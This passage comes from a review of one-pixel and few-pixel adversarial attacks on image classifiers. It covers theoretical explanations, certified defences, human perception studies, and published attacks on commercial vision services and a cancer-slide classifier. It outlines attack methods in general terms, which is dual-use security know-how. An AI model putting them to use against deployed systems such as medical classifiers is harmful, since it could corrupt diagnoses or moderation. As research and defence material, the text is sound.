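When the weights are unequal, changing a single input can be enough. Suppose one weight has a size of 3.3 and the other 1,023 average about 0.097. The overall average is still 0.1, so moving every input by 8/255 still shifts the score by 3.2. But moving only the heavily weighted input from 0 to 1 shifts it by 3.3. Two classifiers with the same average weight are therefore equally vulnerable to small changes in every input, but they can differ greatly in their vulnerability to a few large changes, which depends on the largest weights.

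### Whether one pixel refutes the linear explanation

An adversarial example doesn't always require changes to many inputs, since Su and colleagues' attack changes only one pixel. They argue that the accumulation of many small changes might therefore not be necessary to explain why images are so sensitive. But Goodfellow and colleagues set out to explain why changes too small to notice can have a large effect, and a one-pixel change is not small in that sense. In the last version of the one-pixel paper, the attack moved each colour value of the chosen pixel by an average of 123 to 145 levels out of 255 on the CIFAR-10 networks, which is 15 to 18 times the 8 levels in the example above.

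The linear model also allows both kinds of attack, as the example with one large weight shows. An attack on a few pixels may also succeed because the image was already close to the boundary. If the correct label leads by only 0.2, changing two pixels by their full range is enough even when all weights are 0.1. One-pixel attacks fooled only about 30% of the correctly classified images in the original CIFAR-10 set, and many of the fooled images may have had small margins.

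Accumulation can also happen inside the network. Vargas and Su observed that one pixel's influence can spread from layer to layer, and that later layers can add up the effects.

The gradient measurements described earlier are a stronger objection to the linear explanation. For full changes to single pixels, the effects predicted from the gradient correlated only weakly, and sometimes negatively, with the true effects. The linear model therefore describes small changes to every pixel reasonably well, but describes few-pixel attacks only roughly.

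### About as many pixels as classes

*A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* (Shamir, Safran and colleagues, 2019) argues that the number of pixels an attacker needs to change depends on the number of classes. It begins with 20 flat boundaries that divide the input space into about a million regions. Each region has a pattern of 20 signs, one for each boundary, showing which side of that boundary the region is on.

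If an attacker changes one input by a large enough amount, the signs of that input's weights determine which side of each boundary the point ends up on. There are about a million possible patterns of sides, so with random weights the attacker needs about a million inputs to choose from before one is likely to lead to the desired region. Changing two inputs is much more flexible, because the attacker can also choose the ratio between the changes. Shamir and colleagues estimate that about 250 inputs are then enough. But in their experiment, all the pairs from 250 inputs reached only about 35% of the patterns, so changing two inputs works reliably only when there are considerably more to choose from.

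They then extend the idea to networks built from ReLUs, units that replace negative values with zero. Such a network is linear within each of many regions of the input space. Suppose the attacker wants an image of a 3 to produce the same outputs as an image of an 8:

1. Choose about as many pixels as there are classes.
2. Within the current linear region, adjust those pixels so that all the outputs move slightly towards the outputs for the 8. With about as many adjustable pixels as outputs, this is usually possible.
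3. On entering a new region, recalculate the adjustment for the same pixels, and continue until the outputs match.

The number of changed pixels doesn't grow with the number of steps. On MNIST, Shamir and colleagues found a set of 11 pixels that could switch the network from high confidence in the original digit to high confidence in any other digit.

This argument shows how changing a few pixels can cause a confident error. The attacker gives the altered image the same outputs as the second image, which takes no extra pixels when those outputs are more confident. If the network is 99% confident that the second image is an 8, it becomes 99% confident that the altered 3 is an 8.

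The analysis assumes that pixels can take any real value, and Shamir and colleagues warn that it doesn't apply directly to images. An attacker restricted to valid colours may reach the limits of the allowed range long before the outputs match. The estimate can also be too high for an attacker with a simpler goal. For 1,000 classes it is about 1,000 pixels, but Sparse-RS fooled an ImageNet network almost every time with 50, because it needed only a wrong label, not a particular set of outputs.

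### Near-certainty far from the training data

In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that multiplying almost any input x by a growing factor α brings a ReLU network's confidence toward 100%. Because the network has a finite number of linear regions, αx eventually enters one that it never leaves. From then on, every logit changes at a constant rate, and the fastest-growing logit exceeds the others by an ever larger margin.

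Suppose that in this last region two classes have logits of 0.5α and 0.3α + 2. They tie at α = 10. At α = 30 the first class leads by 4, which gives it a confidence of 98.2%, and at α = 60 it leads by 10, which gives 99.995%. Dividing the logits by a constant temperature only delays the approach to 100%, because the lead still grows without limit.

The theorem has these conditions:

- The network must be piecewise linear. This includes the usual convolutional, pooling and residual layers.
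- No two classes may have logits that respond identically to every input within a region. Hein and colleagues consider this a very weak condition that ordinary trained networks will almost certainly meet.
- The result covers almost every starting input, but not necessarily all of them.
- The input values must be able to grow without limit.

Images don't meet the last condition because their pixel values stay between 0 and 1. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem therefore doesn't directly apply to images. The theorem is still a plausible partial explanation for fooling images, because ordinary training does nothing to keep confidence low so far from the training images.

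The theorem is much less relevant to changing one pixel. A valid change to one colour pixel moves an image by at most 1.73 in ℓ2, so the image stays close to the original. The proof also relies on scaling the whole input, not one pixel. If a pixel affects the two leading logits equally, for example, their difference stays the same however much the pixel changes. Among the few-pixel experiments, RandAdv with p = 100 comes closest to the theorem's setting because it put pixels far outside the normal range, but the theorem doesn't guarantee high confidence there either.

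Hein and colleagues also proved that a radial basis function network with a softmax output behaves differently: its predicted class probabilities approach an even split far from its training data. For ReLU networks, they proposed a training method that generates noise images, searches near each one for the point where the network's confidence is highest, and trains the network to have low confidence there. They report that this greatly reduced confidence on noise and, in some cases, on adversarial examples.

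### An existence theorem for sparse changes

The arguments so far concern particular kinds of classifier. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a result for any classifier that assigns a label to every possible image. They treat an image with n inputs between 0 and 1 as a point in an n-dimensional cube, and each class as a probability distribution over that cube. Let U be the highest density of a class, where 1 means that its images are spread evenly over the whole cube. If the classifier gives this class's label to at most half the cube, then with a probability of at least

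1 − 2U · exp(−s²/n)

a random image of the class is either misclassified already or can get a different label through changes to at most s inputs. The changed inputs stay within the valid range.

The proof uses the fact that, if a set fills at least half of a high-dimensional cube, changing at most s inputs is enough to move nearly any point into it. The exceptions make up at most 2 · exp(−s²/n) of the cube's volume. The other labels together cover at least half the cube, so the same bound applies to them. The share of the class's images that fall among the exceptions is at most U times this bound, which gives the formula.

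A simple classifier shows why so few changes are enough. Suppose it sorts random greyscale images of 1,024 pixels by whether more than half the pixels are brighter than 0.5. The number of bright pixels averages 512 and falls within 32 of that average about 95% of the time. Changing about 33 pixels can therefore flip the label of nearly every image.

The guarantee weakens quickly as a class of images becomes more concentrated. With 1,024 inputs and U = 1, guaranteeing that at least half the images are vulnerable requires changes to 38 inputs. If each input varied independently over only half its range, U would be 2 to the power of 1,024, and the same guarantee would require changes to 854 inputs. Natural images are probably more concentrated still, because neighbouring pixels tend to be similar. If they lie on a lower-dimensional surface, U is infinite and the formula guarantees nothing. Shafahi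 and colleagues suggest getting around this by adding slight noise to every pixel, but the attack is then no longer sparse.

The theorem therefore shows that no classifier can be completely robust on sufficiently varied data, but it doesn't explain why ten pixels are enough on CIFAR-10. Shamir and colleagues make the related objection that the natural images of a class may be a tiny fraction of the inputs that receive its label. If the natural images lie deep inside the region those inputs occupy, an argument about typical points in the region doesn't apply to them.

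More pixels don't by themselves strengthen these bounds. The ℓ2 bound that Shafahi and colleagues derive for a fixed distance doesn't depend on the number of inputs, n. The probability of an adversarial example approaches 1 only if the permitted distance grows with n, for example in proportion to the cube's diameter. *The Role of Input Dimensionality* (2026) leaves out this condition when it summarises the result, stating that for a bounded density the probability approaches 1 as n grows. The sparse bound even becomes weaker as n grows if s stays the same. Shafahi and colleagues conclude from enlarged MNIST digits that how varied the images are matters more than how many pixels they have.

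The theorem also covers only labels, because its classifier has no confidence levels. The label may change when two classes are nearly tied, and the theorem may not apply to a classifier that can decline to answer. An attacker could still push images into the region where such a classifier declines.

### Certificates from incomplete images

A certificate is a proof that no change within a given limit can alter the label of a particular image. Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, obtain certificates by classifying many copies of the image, each with all but k randomly chosen pixels marked as missing. A network trained on such copies labels each one, and the most common label is the final answer.

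A changed pixel can affect a copy only if the copy keeps it. If the image has d pixels and the attacker changes ρ of them, the chance that a copy keeps at least one changed pixel is

Δ = 1 − C(d − ρ, k) / C(d, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For 1,024 pixels with 50 kept and 5 changed, Δ is about 22%. The other 78% of possible copies are identical before and after the attack, so no label can gain or lose more than 22 percentage points of the vote.

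If the winning label has a share p of the votes, the certificate requires p − Δ to be above 0.5. In the example, p must exceed about 72.2%. This condition is sufficient because a label that keeps more than half the votes must win, but it isn't always necessary when there are more than two classes. If the top label has 65% of the votes and the runner-up has 15%, the attack can at most reduce the top label to 43% and raise the runner-up to 37%, so the top label still wins. Levine and Feizi also prove a second form of the certificate, which requires a lead of more than 2Δ over the runner-up, but they use the first in their experiments because it requires an estimate for only one class.

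There are too many possible copies to classify them all, so Levine and Feizi draw 10,000 at random and calculate a lower bound on p that holds with 95% confidence. If 75% of the copies agree, the bound is about 74.3%, which is enough to certify the image against 5 changed pixels but not 6.

Keeping fewer pixels lowers Δ but makes the copies harder to classify. With 50 of 1,024 pixels kept, the first condition cannot certify any image against more than 13 changed pixels, even if all the copies agree. In the table, the median certificate is the largest number of changed pixels against which at least half of all test images are certified with the correct label.

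| Data | Pixels kept | Accuracy | Median certificate | Accuracy of an ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 45 of 784 | 96.72% | 8 pixels | 99.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 75 of 1,024 | 78.25% | 7 pixels | 93.02% |
| CIFAR-10 | 150 of 1,024 | 85.22% | 4 pixels | 93.02% |
| ImageNet | 1,000 of 50,176 | 61.00% | 16 pixels | 76.15% |

The loss of accuracy is small on MNIST but about 15 percentage points on ImageNet and in the first CIFAR-10 row. The ImageNet figures come from only 400 images. Each prediction also requires thousands of runs of the network instead of one.

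Levine and Feizi also tested their MNIST classifier with the Pointwise Attack, which had to change a median of 31 pixels to fool it, compared with 9 for an ordinary network. The certificate guarantees only 8, so the true median is probably between 8 and 31. The figure of 31 may overstate the classifier's robustness, because Sparse-RS was later much stronger than the Pointwise Attack on other MNIST classifiers.

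### Checking every set of pixels

Exact verification works on an ordinary network, without voting or loss of accuracy, but it has to cover a very large number of cases. A 28 by 28 image has about 2.4 trillion sets of five pixels, and each pixel in a set can take any value. Ruan, Wu and colleagues (2018) showed in *Global Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* that it is NP-hard to find the largest number of pixels that can be changed without ever changing the network's answer, so probably no method is fast in every case. Their method calculates lower and upper bounds on this number and narrows the gap between them as it runs.

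Later verifiers save time by checking many sets of pixels at once. If no change to a particular group of 40 pixels can alter the label, then no change to any five of those pixels can either. The verifier therefore needs enough larger groups that every set of five pixels falls within at least one. For example, if an attacker can change two pixels in a seven-pixel image, there are 21 possible pairs, but seven well-chosen groups of three contain all of them.

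*Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* (Shapira, Wiesel and colleagues, 2024) describes how this works. A fast but cautious method first tries to prove that the label holds for a whole group of pixels. If it can't, the verifier splits the group into smaller ones. When a group is as small as the pixel budget, an exact solver determines whether the label holds. An earlier verifier, Calzone, often failed to finish five-pixel cases within five hours. Shapira and colleagues found smaller collections of groups, which made their verifier, CoVerD, 5.1 times as fast as Calzone on average for robust five-pixel cases. CoVerD also verified some six-pixel cases within 42 minutes.

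*FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) drops the requirement that all the changed pixels lie in one group. Its verifier can fix the position of one changed pixel and let the other four be anywhere, so it starts with 784 cases to check instead of 2.4 trillion.

For each case, the verifier calculates a linear function that never exceeds the true margin, then subtracts the most that the permitted pixels could lower it. Suppose this function is 4 for the original image, and the five most damaging pixels could lower it by 1.2, 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. The total is 3.6, so the margin stays at or above 0.4 and the label is safe. If the total were 4.2, the result would be inconclusive, because the true margin may be well above the linear function, and the verifier would fix another pixel and try again. A pixel-limited attacker would make the same calculation against a linear classifier, but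 here the linear function is a guaranteed bound instead of an approximation.

At five pixels, Deng and colleagues verified 87.2% of the candidate cases on fully connected networks, in an average of 75 seconds, and 85.9% on convolutional networks, in an average of 151 seconds. The strongest earlier verifier verified 42.5% and 61.4%, respectively. They tested 13 networks for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10, but used only ten CIFAR-10 images. Because the percentages are shares of the candidate cases, they aren't comparable with robust accuracy on a full test set.

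This is a large improvement for exact verification, but on small networks. Random ablation works on ImageNet, though with lower accuracy and a small statistical risk of error. Both methods certify robustness to far fewer than the 20 changed pixels at which sTRADES still classified 58% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under the strongest attack.

### Certified labels and confidence

A certificate for the label guarantees only that the correct label stays ahead. If the correct label's logit exceeds each of nine rivals' by at least 0.4, its softmax probability could still be as low as 14%. An attacker might therefore reduce a 99% confident answer to a near-tie without violating the certificate. When an image can't be certified, the failed proof doesn't show whether any possible errors would be confident.

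Random ablation limits one kind of confidence, the share of votes a wrong label can receive, because the bound of Δ applies to every label's share. Suppose each copy of a 1,024-pixel image keeps 50 pixels, and 90% of all possible copies are classified correctly while the other 10% all get the same wrong label. An attacker must change at least 11 pixels to make the wrong label win, and at least 32 to give it 90% of the votes. The theory therefore separates an error from a confident error here, but a vote share is not a softmax probability, and the base network may assign a high or low probability to each label it votes for.

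With a small change, *FocusBranch* and similar verifiers could address softmax confidence. If a wrong label has a probability of at least 0.9, the correct label has at most 0.1, so the wrong label's logit must exceed the correct one's by at least about 2.2. A verifier could therefore rule out every error with a confidence of 0.9 or more by proving that the margin, the correct label's logit minus the highest other logit, stays above −2.2 under any five-pixel change. The label could still flip, but this is easier to prove than a margin that stays above zero, and it is the guarantee that a classifier with a rejection threshold of 0.9 needs. *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) treats guarantees about confidence as a separate problem, but the few-pixel certificates described here were designed to guarantee the label.

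## Human observers and deployed systems

Certificates and robust accuracy describe a network that receives exactly the pixels the attacker chose. In practice, a person may look at the image, and a camera, a file format or a commercial service may alter it before the network classifies it. Psychologists have tested whether people can guess a machine's wrong label, which is different from noticing that an image has changed. Researchers have made a commercial service return wrong labels of their choice by changing about 250 pixels, but on only eight images.

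### Guessing the machine's answer

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, told participants about a machine that names what is in a picture and sometimes gives surprising answers. In most of their eight experiments, participants saw an adversarial image and chose the label they thought the machine had given it. They recruited 200 people online for each of the first seven experiments and 400 for the last, and excluded anyone who failed to finish or whose typical response took less than a second.

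The images included Nguyen and colleagues' fooling images, Papernot and colleagues' altered digits, photographs with a small patch of visible noise in one corner, and pictures of 3D objects with a misleading surface texture.

Zhou and Firestone mainly reported how many participants matched the machine more often than chance. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed the data and calculated how often the average participant matched the machine. The table gives both measures.

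| Images | Choice | Participants | Participants above chance | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 patterned fooling images | Machine's label or a random one | 185 | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| The same 48 | Machine's first or second choice | 181 | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| The same 48 | 48 labels, "guess the machine's answer" | 161 | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| The same 48 | 48 labels, "What is this?" | 174 | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
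| 8 fooling images resembling static | Which image fits the label | 167 | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| 100 altered digits | 9 digits | 164 | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| 22 photographs with a patch | Machine's label or a random one | 195 | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
| 106 altered 3D objects | Machine's label or a random one | 368 | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

The two measures give very different impressions. With 48 labels, Zhou and Firestone counted a participant as above chance for matching the machine on two of the 48 images, and also counted half of those who matched it on exactly one. Dujmović and colleagues calculate that about 45% of blindfolded participants would pass this test. The observed 88% is far above that, so the effect is real, but it is small, since none of the 335 people in the two 48-label experiments matched the machine on even half the images.

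The effect is smaller still for the digits, where attackers had changed up to 14% of the pixels. The average participant chose the machine's label for about 16 digits out of 100, compared with 11 expected from guessing. Participants could not choose the digit's original identity, which is the answer most would have given. The task therefore measured whether they could identify the machine's answer when they had to pick a second reading, and most of the time they couldn't.

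The result was much clearer for the patched photographs, where participants preferred the network's wrong label to a random one in 73.5% of their choices. The patch covered about 2% of the image and left the main object untouched, yet the network's confidence in the wrong label was above 75%. The patches sometimes looked like miniature versions of the wrong object, as their creators had noted, so participants may simply have recognised the object in the corner. A change to a small part of an image can thus cause a fairly confident error and still be easy for people to see and interpret.

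### How the choice of labels changes the result

Dujmović and colleagues argue that people were making educated guesses from colours and simple shapes. One fooling image, which the network labels "volcano", contains a glowing orange curve. "Volcano" is an easy guess if the alternatives are unrelated objects. In a new experiment with 200 people, the researchers offered it alongside "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", which fit the curve about as well.

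They did this for ten of the 48 images. Agreement was 49.8% with random alternatives and 28.5% with competing ones, compared with 25% by chance. The network was more than 99% confident in its label even with all 1,000 ImageNet labels available. The researchers chose the competing labels by their own judgement, so 28.5% isn't a natural level of agreement either, but the size of the drop supports their explanation.

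The choice of images mattered just as much. Nguyen and colleagues had made several fooling images for each class, and the network was equally confident in all of them. Agreement was well above chance when Dujmović and colleagues used the images that people had rated most like the class, but below chance when they used those rated least like it. In two further experiments, people performed at chance on noise-like images made to fool a digit classifier and on new static-like images made to fool ImageNet networks.

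The last experiment used 20 fooling images to which at least nine of ten networks gave the same label. People still did worse than chance when the alternatives were competitive. People therefore do not necessarily recognise a pattern that many networks classify the same way.

All five new experiments used fooling images, so Zhou and Firestone's data are the only evidence in this exchange about altered digits and photographs. Dujmović and colleagues cite an experiment more relevant to single pixels, in which researchers altered CIFAR-10 so that one pixel in each training image indicated the class. The networks learned to rely on that pixel and ignored the rest of the picture, whereas people tend to use an object's shape. This shows that a network can learn to depend on one pixel, but not that ordinary training teaches it to.

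### Whether people see the changed pixels

Because participants in their test still read the altered digits correctly, Papernot and colleagues concluded that people could not perceive the changes. But someone can see a stray white dot beside a 7 and still read a 7. Neither Zhou and Firestone nor Dujmović and colleagues asked participants whether they noticed a change, so their results don't show whether such changes are noticeable either.

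Even so, papers often claim that these attacks are invisible. *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack* (Morshed, Islam and colleagues, 2026) states that changing one pixel can reliably mislead a classifier without perceptible changes to the image. Su and colleagues' original attack had a success rate of about 30% and used large colour changes, so "reliably" is too strong and "without perceptible changes" is doubtful.

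Visibility also depends on how people view the image. One pixel is about a quarter of a millimetre wide on an ordinary monitor, so a 32 by 32 picture is only about 8 millimetres wide. If the picture is enlarged tenfold, the changed pixel becomes a square more than 2 millimetres wide. A direct test would show people images with and without a changed pixel, at a stated size and for a stated time, and count false alarms as well as correct detections.

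People can also be influenced by changes they might dismiss as noise. In an experiment that both psychology papers discuss, people saw altered photographs for less than a tenth of a second and became slightly more likely to choose the attacker's label. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) also found that altered images influence people. Neither study tested changes to just a few pixels.

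### Commercial image services

Early query attacks included tests on Clarifai, a company that sells image classification. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016), researchers altered 100 images to fool other networks and then submitted them to Clarifai, which mislabelled a large share of them. Bhagoji and colleagues attacked Clarifai's content moderation model directly, using about 200 queries per image. In the one example they print, the label changed from "drug" at a confidence of 0.99 to "safe" at 0.96, although the content was still clearly visible. They withheld the other images to avoid offending readers.

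The commercial system made this error with high confidence, but the attack could change every pixel by up to 32 levels. Bhagoji and colleagues note that Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan had not tried their attack on a real-world system. They say that attack needs 75,000 queries per image, which is the number for a search that runs all 150 rounds.

Google Cloud Vision, which several later studies attacked, is harder to query than a laboratory network. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* reports that the service returns a list of labels whose length varies by image, and that the full set of possible labels is unknown. According to *Enhancing Targeted Attack Transferability via Diversified Weight Pruning* (2022), the list includes only labels with a confidence above 50%. A softmax can give at most one label more than half the probability, so a list with several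 such labels must use another kind of score, and the service's confidence values are not comparable with softmax confidences.

The pixel-limited test comes from *BRUSLEATTACK* (Vo, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe, 2024), which creates an image of random corner colours, then searches for a set of its pixels to copy into the original. Like Sparse-RS, it keeps a new set only if the loss falls, but it also records which pixels have seemed important and is more likely to keep those. Each position has only one possible new colour, so the search is simpler than in Sparse-RS.

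Vo and colleagues tried to make Google Cloud Vision return a chosen wrong label for eight images. They allowed 5,000 queries per image and changes to 0.5% of the pixels, or about 250 in a 224-by-224 image. Their loss was the gap between the top label's score and the target label's score. Their attack succeeded on all eight images, while Sparse-RS failed on four. Even if the eight images were a random sample, the attack's true success rate could be as low as about 63%.

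Two of the tests in the table set no limit on the number of changed pixels and prepared their images mostly on substitute networks. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) used 20 of these networks, and the study on weight pruning used four. *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) relied on queries to the service itself.

| Test on Google Cloud Vision | Images | Goal | Queries per image | Limit on the change | Success |
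|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* | 50 | Remove the top three labels | Up to 5,000 | No pixel limit | 70% |
| *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* | 100 | Change the top label | 2.9 on average | 12 levels at any pixel | 91% |
| *Enhancing Targeted Attack Transferability via Diversified Weight Pruning* | 100 | Obtain a label close to the target | None to build the image | No pixel limit | 50% |
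| Vo and colleagues | 8 | Obtain the target label | Up to 5,000 | About 250 pixels | 100% |

The success rates show that an attacker who may change every pixel slightly can succeed with very few queries. The pixel-limited attack needed a much larger query budget, but it also had a harder goal than just changing the top label. Because of this difference in goals, and because the service may have changed between 2019 and 2024, the success rates can't be used to rank the attacks.

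Vo and colleagues' attack stops once the target label ranks first, so their test had a pixel limit but did not require high confidence. The very confident Clarifai error was produced without a pixel limit.

### One pixel on a cancer slide

Korpihalkola, Sipola and colleagues (2020), in *One-Pixel Attack Deceives Computer-Assisted Diagnosis of Cancer*, came closer to combining a pixel limit with high confidence when they attacked a medical classifier. Their target was an open-source IBM model that detects mitosis, or cell division, in 64-by-64-pixel pieces of breast cancer slides, scoring each from 0 (normal) to 1 (mitosis). They ran the model in a software container and sent it images as a customer would, which is a realistic kind of access, but they did not test a hospital's system.

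They used differential evolution, as Su and colleagues had, and started only from pieces the model classified correctly with a score above 0.9 or below 0.1. They set the search to push the score as far as possible towards the wrong end, continuing even after it crossed 0.5. In one example, the best score among the first random candidates was already close to 0.5, and it fell to 0.03 after 40 rounds.

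The paper reports that 91% of the attacks on mitosis images brought the score below 0.5, but that figure excludes 1,594 searches that ended immediately because none of the first candidates had much effect. If those searches are counted as failures, the attack succeeded on 3,407 of 5,343 images, or 64%. For 895 images, about 17% of the total, the score fell below 0.05, so the model was at least 95% confident that an image showing mitosis was normal. These results are much stronger evidence for confident one-pixel errors than a single striking photograph, although they come from one model with only two classes.

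Attacks in the other direction almost never worked. The search ended immediately for all but 205 of the 80,725 normal images. The researchers report that 173 of those 205 attacks raised the score above 0.5, but they also give a median final score of 0.31, which is impossible if 84% of the scores were above 0.5. The figures would be consistent if 173 were the number that stayed below 0.5. Either way, the attack succeeded on at most about 0.2% of the normal images.

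The altered pixels were often conspicuous. Pure yellow was the most common color, and in the successful example it appears as a bright dot in a dark area. Korpihalkola and colleagues first write that a person might not be able to tell the images apart, but later concede that the pixel may be prominent and easy to detect. They suggest that an attacker could add the pixel just before the automated analysis, when nobody would be looking at the image.

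The abstract describes reversing a diagnosis by changing one pixel of a whole slide, but the experiment measured only the label of a small piece. A slide contains many pieces, and hiding one dividing cell may not change the overall assessment. An attacker might have to alter a pixel in each of many pieces, and would need access to the image files.

These attacks on commercial and medical classifiers were all demonstrations by researchers, not recorded cases of misuse. Morshed and colleagues reviewed 32 studies of one-pixel attacks, from a search that ran to February 2026, and criticised the field's reliance on toy benchmarks and a narrow range of datasets. Their priorities for future research include transformers, the type of network behind many current vision systems, and defences for real-world use. In Vo and colleagues' laboratory tests, an ImageNet transformer resisted their targeted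 few-pixel attack better than two convolutional networks did, which suggests that the type of network affects vulnerability.

### Cameras, resizing and compression

A one-pixel attack depends on a particular colour at a particular position, and ordinary image processing can change both. Suppose an attacker alters one pixel of a 1,024 by 1,024 photograph by 200 levels, and a service shrinks the photograph to 224 by 224 by averaging. Each new pixel combines about 21 old ones, so the change falls to less than 10 levels. If the service instead keeps one pixel from each group of about 21, the altered pixel has about a 1 in 21 chance of being kept.

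Compression can also weaken an isolated pixel. JPEG stores fine detail less precisely than broad variations in brightness, and often stores colour at a lower resolution. A bright yellow dot may therefore fade and spread into neighbouring pixels. Korpihalkola and colleagues used PNG files, which preserve every pixel value exactly.

A camera adds further difficulties. If a road sign 60 centimetres wide fills 32 pixels of a photograph, one pixel covers almost 2 centimetres of the sign. An attacker would need a sticker of about that size, but it would usually fall across several camera pixels, and its colour would mix with those around it. Its position in the image would also change as a car approached. When Vargas and Su moved successful one-pixel changes to a neighbouring pixel, only about a third still worked.

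Morshed and colleagues cite a study in which one-pixel attacks changed how a network recognised traffic signs. Whether this matters on a real road depends on whether the attack altered the sign itself or a stored picture of it. Zhou and Firestone write, without having tested it themselves, that most attacks on flat images fail after rotation, resizing or blurring, and usually work only if the network receives the digital file directly. They expect visible patterns to be a greater danger to cameras than faint changes to every pixel. Some of the 3D objects in their experiments came from an attack that works from several angles and even on printed objects.

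An attacker who can query the complete system avoids some of these problems, because every trial image goes through the same resizing and compression as the final one. The attacker can therefore keep only the changes that survive this processing. The 250-pixel changes that fooled Google Cloud Vision must have survived whatever processing the service applied.

When a system's processing varies from one query to the next, an attacker has more trouble telling whether a change to the image helped. Vo and colleagues tested a defence that adds random noise to each submitted image, using 500 ImageNet photographs and a limit of 5,000 queries. When the attack could change about 100 pixels, the undefended network classified 1.0% of the photographs correctly and the defended one 42.6%. A camera would also make the effect of a change harder to judge, because no two photographs of a scene are exactly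 alike.
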